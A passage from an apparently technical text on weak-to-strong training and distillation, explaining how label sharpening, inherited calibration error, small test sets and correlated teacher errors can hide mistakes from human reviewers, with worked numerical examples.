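People can review only a small share of a model's outputs, so they often focus on low-confidence cases. In the example at the start of this section, a rule to review labels below 0.9 would select every case before sharpening and none after sharpening at T = 0.25. That temperature raises any two-class label above 0.9 if its original confidence was above 0.63. Raising the threshold to 0.9998 would in principle select the original cases again, but few students reproduce their targets that precisely, and with hard labels no threshold can recover those cases. A developer can avoid this problem by storing the teacher's original confidence with each sharpened label and using it to choose cases for review.

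Calibration is the natural check on confidence. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student which closely imitates its teacher also inherits its calibration error. For two possible answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy can differ between the two models by at most

√(1 − e^(−D)),

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher. At D = 0.01 this is about 0.10, so if the teacher's confidence is off by 0.20 on average, the student's is off by at least 0.10. In their experiments with small language models, larger students also tended to be worse calibrated, so a developer should test the student as well as the teacher. But a calibration test on all questions together would have passed the labels sharpened at T = 0.39 in the first example, even though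 the confidence in the 10% group was completely wrong.

A small set of trusted labels measures average accuracy well but is poor at detecting rare errors. Suppose the teacher is always wrong on a group that makes up 1% of inputs. A random test set of 300 examples contains three from that group on average, and 5% of such test sets contain none. Three errors raise the measured error rate by one point, which is less than the standard error of 1.7 points if the overall error rate is around 10%. The rare cases may matter most. If one message in 1,000 asks a chatbot for help with a serious crime, a filter that lets every message through is 99.9% accurate.

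Measuring accuracy separately for each subgroup can reveal systematic errors, and the developer can collect more examples of the groups that matter. With 50 examples of a group and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is nearly six points, so the test would detect a 30-point drop but probably miss a five-point one. The developer also has to know which groups to test. Burns and colleagues note that most methods for removing bias assume a known bias, whereas nobody knows in advance what a weak teacher will get wrong. Testing only a few familiar biases is risky, because *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* reports that a model's overall robustness can stay the same after distillation while its individual biases change considerably.

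Disagreement between models can point to suspicious labels even when no true labels are available. If two teachers are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of questions and are both wrong on only 1%. People who review the disagreements would then find 90% of each teacher's errors. If all their errors come from the same false rule, the teachers never disagree and are both wrong on 10%. The second model should therefore have learned from different data. The student is a poor choice because its training pushes it to agree with the teacher. An earlier version of the teacher probably shares many of the same mistakes.
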